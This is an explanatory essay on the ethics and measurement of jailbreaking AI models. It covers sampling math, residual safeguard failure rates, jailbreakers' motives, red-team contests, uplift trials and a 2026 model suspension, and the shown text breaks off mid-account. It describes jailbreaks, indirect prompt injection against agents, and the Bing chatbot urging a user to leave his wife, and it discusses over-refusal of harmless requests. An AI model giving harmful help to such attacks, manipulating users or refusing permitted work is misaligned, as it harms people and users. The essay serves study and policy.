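# The ethics of provoking unpredictable or harmful responses from AI models

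## What is a digital incantation, and why are its results unpredictable?

In informal talk about artificial intelligence, an incantation is a prompt (the text a person or program gives a model to respond to) whose wording has a large effect that its author cannot fully explain or predict. *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, an article by Landymore on the technology site Futurism, uses the word for work by Icaro Lab in Italy. Landymore reports that the lab's researchers rewrote harmful requests as poems and tried them on 25 AI models. The poems they wrote by hand drew forbidden answers in more than 60 percent of attempts on average, and the lab withheld them from a study that was still awaiting peer review.

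The poems were jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that make a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to keep a model from giving harmful help. Elicitation is a broader term for deliberately drawing out any behaviour that a model does not show in ordinary use, including harmless or even welcome behaviour. Red teaming is defined by its purpose, which is to find and fix failures in a system by provoking them. A fraudster could use the same jailbreak as a tester. Many incantations have nothing to do with safeguards. For example, people who make pictures with AI share phrases that improve the results, though nobody can explain why.

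### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the model produces a reply. The model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

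Suppose the text so far is "She sat down on the", and only three words can come next: "chair" with a score of 2, "floor" with a score of 1 and "piano" with a score of 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. "Chair" gets a probability of 66.5 percent, "floor" 24.5 percent and "piano" 9 percent. Anyone who runs the prompt a hundred times should expect "piano" about nine times, but won't know in advance which runs will produce it.

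A setting called temperature changes these odds. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the formula, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between the words' scores and a value above 1 narrows them.

| Word | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| floor | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| piano | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

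As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "chair" approaches 100 percent. Always taking the top token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same reply to the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers seldom use it with large models, because the writing is generic and repetitive.

Each draw also affects the ones after it. Once "piano" is in the text, the model computes its next probabilities for a sentence about someone sitting on a piano, so two runs of the same prompt can produce very different replies. A long reply is also likely to contain an unlikely token, even if the chance at each step is small. If each step has a 1 percent chance of producing one, a 200-token reply has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, of containing at least one.

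Users of some recent models cannot adjust the temperature, so the vendor alone decides how far the odds are flattened or sharpened. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. According to a reply in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow such settings either.

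### Why safeguards lower the odds of harm without removing them

A model first learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text, including much that people would not want it to repeat. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with correct responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of replies to the same text, usually labelled "accepted" and "rejected" by people, to train the model to produce the accepted kind. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted reply is a refusal, and the rejected one begins to explain how.

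This training raises and lowers scores but does not delete the rejected reply. Softmax turns any score, however low, into a probability above zero. Some sampling rules discard the least likely tokens, but this only partly helps, because a harmful reply can consist of ordinary words.

Training also works from examples, which can't cover every way to phrase a request. Federico Pierucci, one of the Icaro researchers, says in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that a text can take endless forms, many of which will look less alarming than the original. Angell, Singhal and colleagues found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that rewriting a harmful question could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewriting was not meant to deceive the model.

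Filters add a further layer. They are separate programs, called classifiers, that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists one for biology and one for cybersecurity. When either blocks a request, the customer's software receives a response marked as a refusal, with the policy area named, and can try another model. Classifiers block some innocent requests and miss some harmful ones.

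Suppose that, after training, a model still gives a harmful reply in one out of 1,000 conversations of some kind, and the filter misses one out of 100 of those replies. If the two fail independently, the user reads something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an unusual phrasing that gets past the training may well get past the filter for the same reason.

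Angell and colleagues measured the first of these layers directly. They asked five openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful questions from a standard test set, without any jailbreak wording. Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, and an automated judge scored the answers.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer on one greedy try | Questions with at least one in 10,000 draws |
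|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models tied on a single try but finished ten points apart, so a quick test can miss real differences. Judging errors may inflate the figures in the right-hand column. With 10,000 answers to every question, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a "harmful" result for about 63 percent of the questions. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests that the judge errs much less often, and the general finding still holds. The models are also small by current standards, and the experiment left out the filters that commercial services add.

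Lowering a model's temperature does not eliminate safety failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026), an independent researcher, ran each prompt in a fixed set 100 times at several temperatures. About 5.5 percent of replies were safety failures at temperature zero, compared with 7.6 percent at temperature 1. Broadwater concludes that random sampling at high temperatures cannot fully explain the failures. This may be because a low temperature favours the most probable reply, which for some prompts is the harmful one.

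### Three senses of "unpredictable"

Some of the unpredictability comes from random sampling. A model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt sent twice can get two different replies. As with dice, even someone who knows the odds can't predict the result. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would in principle remove this randomness.

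Users may also fail to foresee a reply. Willison, a programmer whose essay on the subject is discussed below, gives a harmless example from image generation. Users discovered by experimenting that adding the words "Trending on artstation", a reference to a site where artists show their work, improved the pictures. How well users can predict a result depends on their experience, what other people have shared and what the developer has documented, so a reply that surprises a newcomer may be routine to a professional model tester.

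Models also behave in ways their developers did not foresee, as they did with the Icaro poems. DW reports that major developers already tested their models against computed strings of text that disrupt safety behaviour, and trained the models to withstand them. Ordinary verse still bypassed the safeguards. Pierucci could not say whether the metre, the rhyme or the metaphor was responsible, and Landymore quotes the team as saying that the technique "shouldn't work", since the harmful content remains visible. Resistance to the poems did not rise with general capability either. Google's Gemini 2.5 answered all of the handwritten poems, while OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5 nano answered none.

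These kinds of surprise can occur separately. A model using greedy decoding has no randomness in principle, yet it may give an answer that neither its user nor its developer expected. A harmful reply that appears once in 10,000 samples is random in the strictest sense, but a developer who has measured that rate has foreseen it, as has a user who sends the same request 10,000 times to get it.

### Rare replies in aggregate

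Chance events become regular in large numbers. If one in 100,000 conversations produces a harmful reply, a service that handles a million conversations a day will average ten harmful replies a day. If the conversations are independent, the daily count will fall between four and seventeen on about 97 days out of 100, and a day with none should occur roughly once in 60 years. Nobody can predict which users will receive the harmful replies, but the developer can still plan for them, much as an insurer plans for house fires.

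Tests before release can easily miss behaviour this rare. A trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of turning up even one such reply, so 99 trials in 100 would find nothing wrong. Angell and colleagues do a similar sum with a rate of one in a million and a million queries a day, which comes to an average of one harmful output daily. (The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63 percent.)

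Two groups have worked on ways to measure such rates without running millions of conversations. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its replies, and weight each one by how probable it would have been in the original. This lets them estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, starts from a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a reply drawn at random shows a given behaviour. For many queries this probability is small but above zero, even when nearly every reply is a refusal.

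Most of the danger at scale comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the riskiest queries this score rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. If each of n queries gets one reply, the service's overall risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be large even if every p is tiny. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value.

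A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still tell whether to expect one incident a month or one a day. A larger problem is that the method assumes queries in the test resemble queries after release. Jones and colleagues tested adversaries who do not adapt to the model's replies, but real adversaries do. Once a working jailbreak circulates, thousands of people may send the same prompt in a week, and the rate of one in 100,000 for ordinary traffic no longer applies. Aggregate forecasts therefore handle the random draw well, but they handle wording that nobody has tried yet much less well.

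### The magic metaphor

The comparison between prompts and spells is older than the Futurism headline, and some of its promoters were programmers. Simon Willison (2022) explained why he liked it in *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?* In ordinary programming, people can look up what each command does in a reference manual, but there was no such manual for prompting GPT-3 or the image generator Stable Diffusion. People tried fragments of text, kept the ones that worked, combined them and traded them with other people, and even the models' makers could not fully explain a fragment's effect. Willison also thought that stories about wizards who lose control of forces they do not understand conveyed something true about the risks.

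After a debate on Twitter, he partly changed his mind. "These systems are not magic," he wrote. "They're mathematics." He still thought the metaphor worked well among engineers, who would not take it literally, but he now thought it harmful for the general public because it suggests that people will never be able to understand or control the systems.

Anthropologists have since taken the comparison more seriously than he did. Malefyt and Artz (2026), in *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, defend it with theories of ritual language. Bronisław Malinowski, who studied the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific a century ago, held that a spell's force lies in its exact wording. Stanley Tambiah argued that a magical rite should be judged by whether it brings about the right results rather than by whether it is true. The philosopher J. L. Austin described utterances that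 perform an action, as when an official pronounces a couple married. Malefyt and Artz argue that a good prompt, like a good rite, needs precise language, a proper setting and a fixed order of steps. They compare prompting only to the practical side of magic and explicitly exclude spirits and cosmology.

Malefyt and Artz argue that the magic of AI, which other writers treat as sinister, can also inspire people and help them produce good work. As examples of the sinister view, they cite press reports of users drawn into delusions by long conversations with chatbots, and Campolo and Crawford, who used the phrase "enchanted determinism" in 2020 to warn that an air of magic can excuse AI from blame for its failures.

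That may be so, but the warning about blame still holds, since a technology can be inspiring and still give its makers an excuse. Their evidence also fits the metaphor less well than they suppose. It comes from a set of research tools that Artz built, whose prompts specify the task, the material and the format of the answer. It is easy to see why a request for three marketing strategies in 200 words gets a more useful reply than "Tell me about marketing". Those prompts are clear instructions, and the people who write them can largely predict their effects. The term "incantation" best suits prompts whose effects have no such explanation, like the artists' phrase or the Icaro poems.

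Austin's idea also applies imperfectly to prompts. A marriage pronouncement works because a community recognises the official's authority, whereas a prompt works by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. *How to do things with prompts*, a post on the science blog Making Science Public, also draws on Malinowski and Austin, but argues that people who write prompts well are not magicians and that prompts are closer to ordinary requests, such as asking someone to open a window.

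The metaphor is a fair description of what prompting feels like, since people do proceed by trial and error and some wordings have effects that nobody can explain. But it leaves out the manufacturer. A spell in a story belongs to whoever speaks it and calls on forces that no one owns, whereas a language model is a company's product. Anthropic sells the use of Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output, and whether a customer pays for a refusal that comes before any output depends on the category of the refusal. On the same page, Anthropic announces an additional filter and a new default for how much reasoning the model does before it answers. These are the company's decisions, and they can change what a given wording does. The Futurism headline mentions the researchers and their incantations, but the companies that built the models, including OpenAI,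 Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, appear only in the body.

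## Who provokes such responses, and why?

Within hours of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people were trying to make it misbehave, an activity that had no settled name. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with 28 people who deliberately provoked abnormal output from language models. The researchers first approached the most active contributors to online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). The group included professors, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone who tests computer systems' security by breaking into them) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four of the 28 gave their gender as male. The researchers had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview.

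Participants called what they did prompt engineering, hacking, gaming, alchemy or spellcasting. One liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models", though he noted that it makes the model sound like a person. Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) and defined it by five features: people look for a model's limits, have no malicious intent, work by hand rather than with automated tools, build on one another's discoveries, and have an "alchemist mindset".

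The researchers used this term for a willingness to mix things together without knowing why they work. One participant compared his techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. He thought that talk of spells and demons kept people honest about how little they understood. His view is compatible with Willison's later doubts about the metaphor, because he was describing jokes among a few enthusiasts and Willison was concerned with the general public.

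Most participants provoked these responses in their own time and for its own sake. Some were curious, like the man who would wonder whether a model would do a certain thing and then spend an hour or two on trial and error. Many found it fun. One participant tried and failed to get a fight scene between two fictional characters, and was delighted when they discussed their feelings and hugged instead. Others worried about harm. One wanted people to see that safeguards break down quickly against a clever opponent, and not to believe that OpenAI's chief executive had the technology under control. Some participants also had outside rewards, including wages for a few, the hope of a job, and attention, as when one participant's comic rewriting of a pop song reached 100,000 people.

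The word "non-malicious" in the definition partly reflects what participants said and partly reflects who was studied. No participant admitted to wanting to do harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to disclose illegal activity. Their definition also excludes secret jailbreaking. They first recruited people who publish their results, then acquaintances those people were willing to name, so a fraudster who kept a working jailbreak to himself would not have been in the sample. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why people jailbreak openly, but they provide almost no evidence of how common bad motives are.

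The community has also grown. One participant in the winter of 2022–23 estimated that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people. In April 2026 The Guardian reported on a server on Discord, a chat platform, with almost 9,000 jailbreakers. Its organiser gave political reasons for his involvement but also had doubts. People join a server for many other reasons, including to copy what others have found.

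### What ordinary users report

A survey can reach people who would never call themselves jailbreakers. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from the 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 351 said a chatbot had refused them something, and 231 said they had tried to get the answer anyway. That is about a quarter of the regular users and two thirds of those who remembered a refusal.

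Grosse and Ebert asked the 231 users who had tried to get round a refusal for their reasons, and allowed more than one. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries was a reason for 129 of them, entertainment for 121, and wanting specific information for 120, each a little over half of the group. Women made up 42 percent of the regular users but 26 percent of this group, so men were again overrepresented, though less heavily than among Inie's interviewees.

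These figures depend on a very broad definition of jailbreaking, which includes politely rephrasing a question after a refusal, whether or not the rephrasing worked. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better. The category of "specific information" is also too wide to reveal much about anyone's ethics, because it could cover a medical question, a gory paragraph or a recipe for poison. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done and why.

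Two people added reasons of their own. One was writing a book with a chatbot's help and needed a violent scene. The other said the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Both had run into what developers call over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request, and both blamed the safeguard. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, suggests how such irritation arises. Flat refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions, and partial answers drew the least negative. The form of the reply accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04 percent. Participants were judging the chatbot's conduct, so the result doesn't show what they would think of a jailbreaker. It does suggest that people may resent a blunt refusal however good the reason behind it.

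Chat logs avoid the problem of self-report but have others. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023 for wording typical of insults, threats and jailbreaks. Jailbreak wording appeared in about 0.4 percent of users' messages. It was concentrated in the first message of a conversation, whereas insults and threats became more common as the conversation went on. Many people evidently arrived with a jailbreak ready, while others got angry during the conversation.

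Much of the jailbreaking was copied. The search found 6,403 messages with jailbreak wording but only 2,199 different texts, and a single template accounted for 191 of the messages. Inie's interviewees improvised and traded ideas, but many people in these logs pasted in text that a stranger may have written. The logs don't reveal their purposes, because a prankster and a thief who paste the same template look identical. The conversations also came largely from a site where people test and compare models, so Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary use. A search for known jailbreak wording would also miss most people who just rephrase a refused question.

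### Prizes, jobs and civic duty

When Inie and colleagues held their interviews, formal teams for attacking language models barely existed. One participant said his external motive was to get hired to do it. Such jobs now exist, and public competitions have become one way to get them.

The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a website belonging to Gray Swan, an AI security company. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants tried to make AI agents, models equipped with tools such as email or file access, carry out specified harmful actions. The organisers concealed the models' names, and they simulated the tools so that successful attacks harmed nobody. Zou and colleagues counted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents,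 of which more than 60,000, or about one in 30, succeeded.

The prize pool was $171,800. Gray Swan reports that 161 people out of thousands won money, an average of about $1,070 each, and that the ten best also won fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the institute. Some prizes rewarded speed, being first to break a particular model, or spotting over-refusals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a competition of this kind ran repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced another in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes, intended to attract new testers from all backgrounds.

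Governments have appealed to something like civic duty. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise held in late 2024 under NIST, the US standards body. 457 people enrolled to draw as many rule-breaking outputs as they could from three models. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run the exercise and recruited broadly, partly to bring the public into decisions about AI.

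Prizes make a contestant's motive less important to the organizers. A student who only wants the money and a volunteer who fears for public safety can find the same flaw, and the developer learns the same thing from both. But prizes also give contestants reason to look for flaws that earn points and to move on after finding one, so a flaw that is slow to find and that no scoring rule covers may be left to people who search out of curiosity.

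### Artists and journalists

Several of Inie's interviewees made art with models. In *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, Keturakis (2026), a scholar at Kaunas University of Technology, has a theory of why jailbreaks might count as art. He places them in a tradition of using machines for something other than their purpose. One of his examples is the London-based artist Micheál O'Connell, who goes through supermarket self-checkouts without buying anything and collects receipts that prove it. Keturakis calls this deliberate "artificial stupidity", a refusal to behave as expected in an automated environment. He argues that a jailbreak is both a technical tool and a story that leads its user to reflect.

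The comparison explains the appeal, but a jailbreak, unlike a receipt for nothing, can be useful to other people. Someone with no interest in art can copy a jailbreak that works as a piece of writing and use it as a tool. Keturakis recognises that a jailbreak can be both, and asks whether the ethics of hypnosis could offer rules for people who work with AI.

Journalists provoke models to show readers what the models will do. In the best-known case, in February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent about two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He steered the conversation toward the subject of hidden wishes. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the transcript and acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot further than most users would. Within days Microsoft limited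 the length of conversations.

Readers learned something that Microsoft had not told them in its announcements, and the company changed its product. Still, readers could not tell from one transcript how often an ordinary user would get such replies, and a reporter has a professional interest in the strangest ones. Like the interviewee whose joke reached 100,000 people, the reporter had mixed motives. Serving the public and attracting an audience were both reasons to publish the transcript.

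### People who want the output itself

Testers want a jailbroken reply mainly as evidence that a safeguard failed, so any forbidden reply would do. Other people want the specific thing that the safeguard blocks, which is sometimes a certain kind of relationship. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collects dialogues that users of a social chatbot had posted on a Korean online forum. Some users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, while others wanted sexual conversation or were trying to "tame" it.

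In other cases the output harms someone. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent. On the message board 4chan, participants in a thread for making such images discussed both jailbroken general-purpose models and models anyone can download. These people don't fit Inie and colleagues' definition, although they too share methods and learn from one another.

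Motives are harder to determine on cybercrime forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) gathered 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Forum members requested and traded jailbreaks of mainstream chatbots, and discussed using generated text and images in schemes for fraud, harassment or easy income. But much of the talk resembled that of Inie's hobbyists. People posted excitedly about tools that would discuss forbidden subjects and speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found little sign that jailbroken models helped beginners commit crimes, although they note that people who profit from a method may have less reason to post about it.

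### Does a good motive change the act?

Suppose four people send the same prompt to the same model, and each receives the same convincing fraudulent email. A tester reports it to the developer, a hobbyist laughs and closes the window, a journalist prints two sentences of it, and a fraudster sends it to 10,000 addresses.

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) offers one way to sort the people who provoke such responses. Mill held that a person's motive bears on the worth of the person but not on whether the action is right. Someone who saves a drowning man does right, he wrote, whether out of duty or in the hope of payment. In a note to the book, he distinguished the motive, which is the feeling that leads someone to act, from the intention, which is what the person sets out to do. On this view, a contestant who wants prize money and a volunteer who fears for the public act equally well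 if both intend to report the flaw. A fraudster who gets the same reply is doing something different, because his prompt is the first step in a plan to cheat people.

People who think ethics is also about character may object to provoking a model for fun even when nobody else sees the result. A man who spends his evenings getting a model to produce racist abuse for amusement may be practising contempt. One of Inie's interviewees took the opposite view. If a private chatbot says something rude and only the person who provoked it sees it, he asked, "who cares, right?" He thought the problem began when the attack reached other people, as when users tricked chatbots on social media into insulting strangers. His test works well for rude remarks but less well for a method that could injure people, since whoever obtains it can use it later or pass it on.

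Whoever wrote the template that appeared 191 times in the chat logs may have meant no harm, but that had no influence on what the people who copied it wanted. Nor does a good motive make up for carelessness, such as leaving dangerous output where others can find it. Motive matters most when it determines what a person does next, but a developer has little evidence for judging it then. All four conversations about the fraudulent email contain identical text, and only one of the four people has written to explain their reasons.

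## How much harm can a successful jailbreak do?

A fraudster who gets a model to write a convincing email could have written one himself, copied an old scam, or tried a model with weaker safeguards. If three of 10,000 recipients would have fallen for the old scam and five fall for the model's email, the jailbreak accounts for two of the victims. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available means.

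All five victims have still lost their money, and the fraudster has wronged all five. Uplift measures how much the safeguard's failure mattered, not how badly the user behaved. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate harms her just as much even if a dozen other tools could have produced the same picture.

The size of the uplift also depends on what counts as "other means". *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, treats the choice of this baseline as an open question. If five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, jailbreaking one gives a criminal nothing he couldn't get from the other four. Each company can truthfully report an uplift of zero, although the five together have made the crime easier. A baseline without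 any AI models would reveal their joint effect, but it would show little about whether one company fixing its safeguards would help.

### Text, instructions and actions

People can write insults without help, so a jailbreak that produces one offensive reply adds almost nothing to what they can already do. It adds more when the model produces abuse or fraud in bulk. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses the term "throughput uplift" for an increase in the scale and speed of attacks, which can matter even if each attack is no better than before.

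Dangerous instructions cause harm only if someone follows them, so the harm depends on whether they are correct, whether the reader can tell, and whether the reader has the skill and materials to carry them out. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers state what tools, skills and resources they assume attackers have. These attackers range from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, well-funded teams of hackers. Instructions that a novice can't understand may save an expert a week of work, or may contain only what the expert already knows.

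A jailbroken model connected to tools can do damage without a person having to act on its output. In *Explained*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Kumari contrasts a basic chatbot, where a jailbreak immediately produces only forbidden text, with a model that has access to a company's databases and software. She reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. The same jailbreak might make a shop's chatbot write a rude poem and make an agent at the same shop disclose customers' records. Much of the harm therefore depends on what the business has allowed the agent to access.

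### A trial with 153 novices

Developers often estimate uplift in biology by giving models written questions, and models now outperform experts on several such tests. But laboratory work also requires keeping cells alive and handling equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether good answers lead to good laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had little or no laboratory experience.

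For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants with access to them were in roughly the position of someone whose jailbreak had already got past the filters.

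The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Specialists had predicted 27 percent and experienced forecasters 12 percent.

Secondary results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They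 devised that analysis after learning that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

Errors in the models' advice may explain why they helped so little. In the chat logs, the models gave usable step-by-step guidance for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping.

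So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant that AI help raised the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. The finding rules out that AI turned novices into virologists, at least with these models and in eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a modest uplift.

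The trial is also weak evidence about other users. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which most of these participants could not. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the organisers supplied, but would be free of their ban on studying outside the sessions. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, though GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, partly because specialised biology tools have since reduced some of the errors that held their participants back.

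### What testers and developers report about 2026 models

The strongest claims about newer models concern computer security, where a model can do much of the work itself and no manual skill is needed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic knows the model better than outsiders do, but it also profits from a reputation for having built the most powerful model.

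Independent testers have mostly measured how easily safeguards break. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, and sometimes across several models. The institute employs specialists, so an ordinary user should expect to need longer.

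In July the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit's testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

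| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The zeros apply to a basic set of known attacks, and an inventive attacker might do better. FAR.AI also notes that someone refused by one model can take the request to another. This weakens the case for treating any single company's safeguards as the last barrier. It also means that jailbreaking the best-guarded model gives little extra help to a criminal for whom Grok is capable enough.

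Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons broke the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7 percent of the time and those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25 percent chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies can close suspicious accounts.

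A safeguard can fail without anyone being hurt. No one in these tests tried to use the replies to build or attack anything, so the tests cannot replace a trial like the one in Cambridge.

### Evidence of real misuse

AI companies can see some criminal use in their own records. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts whose holders used AI in cyber operations. Together, their activity covered all 14 tactics in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, from scouting a target to damaging it. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year it studied to 56 percent in the second.

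This is good evidence that criminals use these systems at many stages of an attack, but weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody can rerun the same attacks without the model. The company chose the accounts and devised the risk score, and better detection could also have changed which accounts it caught. Not every account in such a sample involves a jailbreak, since criminals can often get what they need through requests that look innocent.

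The forum study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas found little sign that AI helped beginners. That does not contradict these records, because a company can also see skilled attackers who never post on forums.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which staff at the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked models to help prepare for terrorist activity. The staff judged that almost a third of the replies gave meaningful uplift. That rate is troubling, because no model should help with such requests. But the requests came from testers, so the figure doesn't measure how often extremists ask for this help or whether any attack became easier. The staff were also judging the content of the replies, which in the laboratory trial was a poor guide to what novices could do.

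### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, all users of two AI models lost access to them because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

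According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might use to break in. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report and, on Friday 12 June, imposed export controls on both models.

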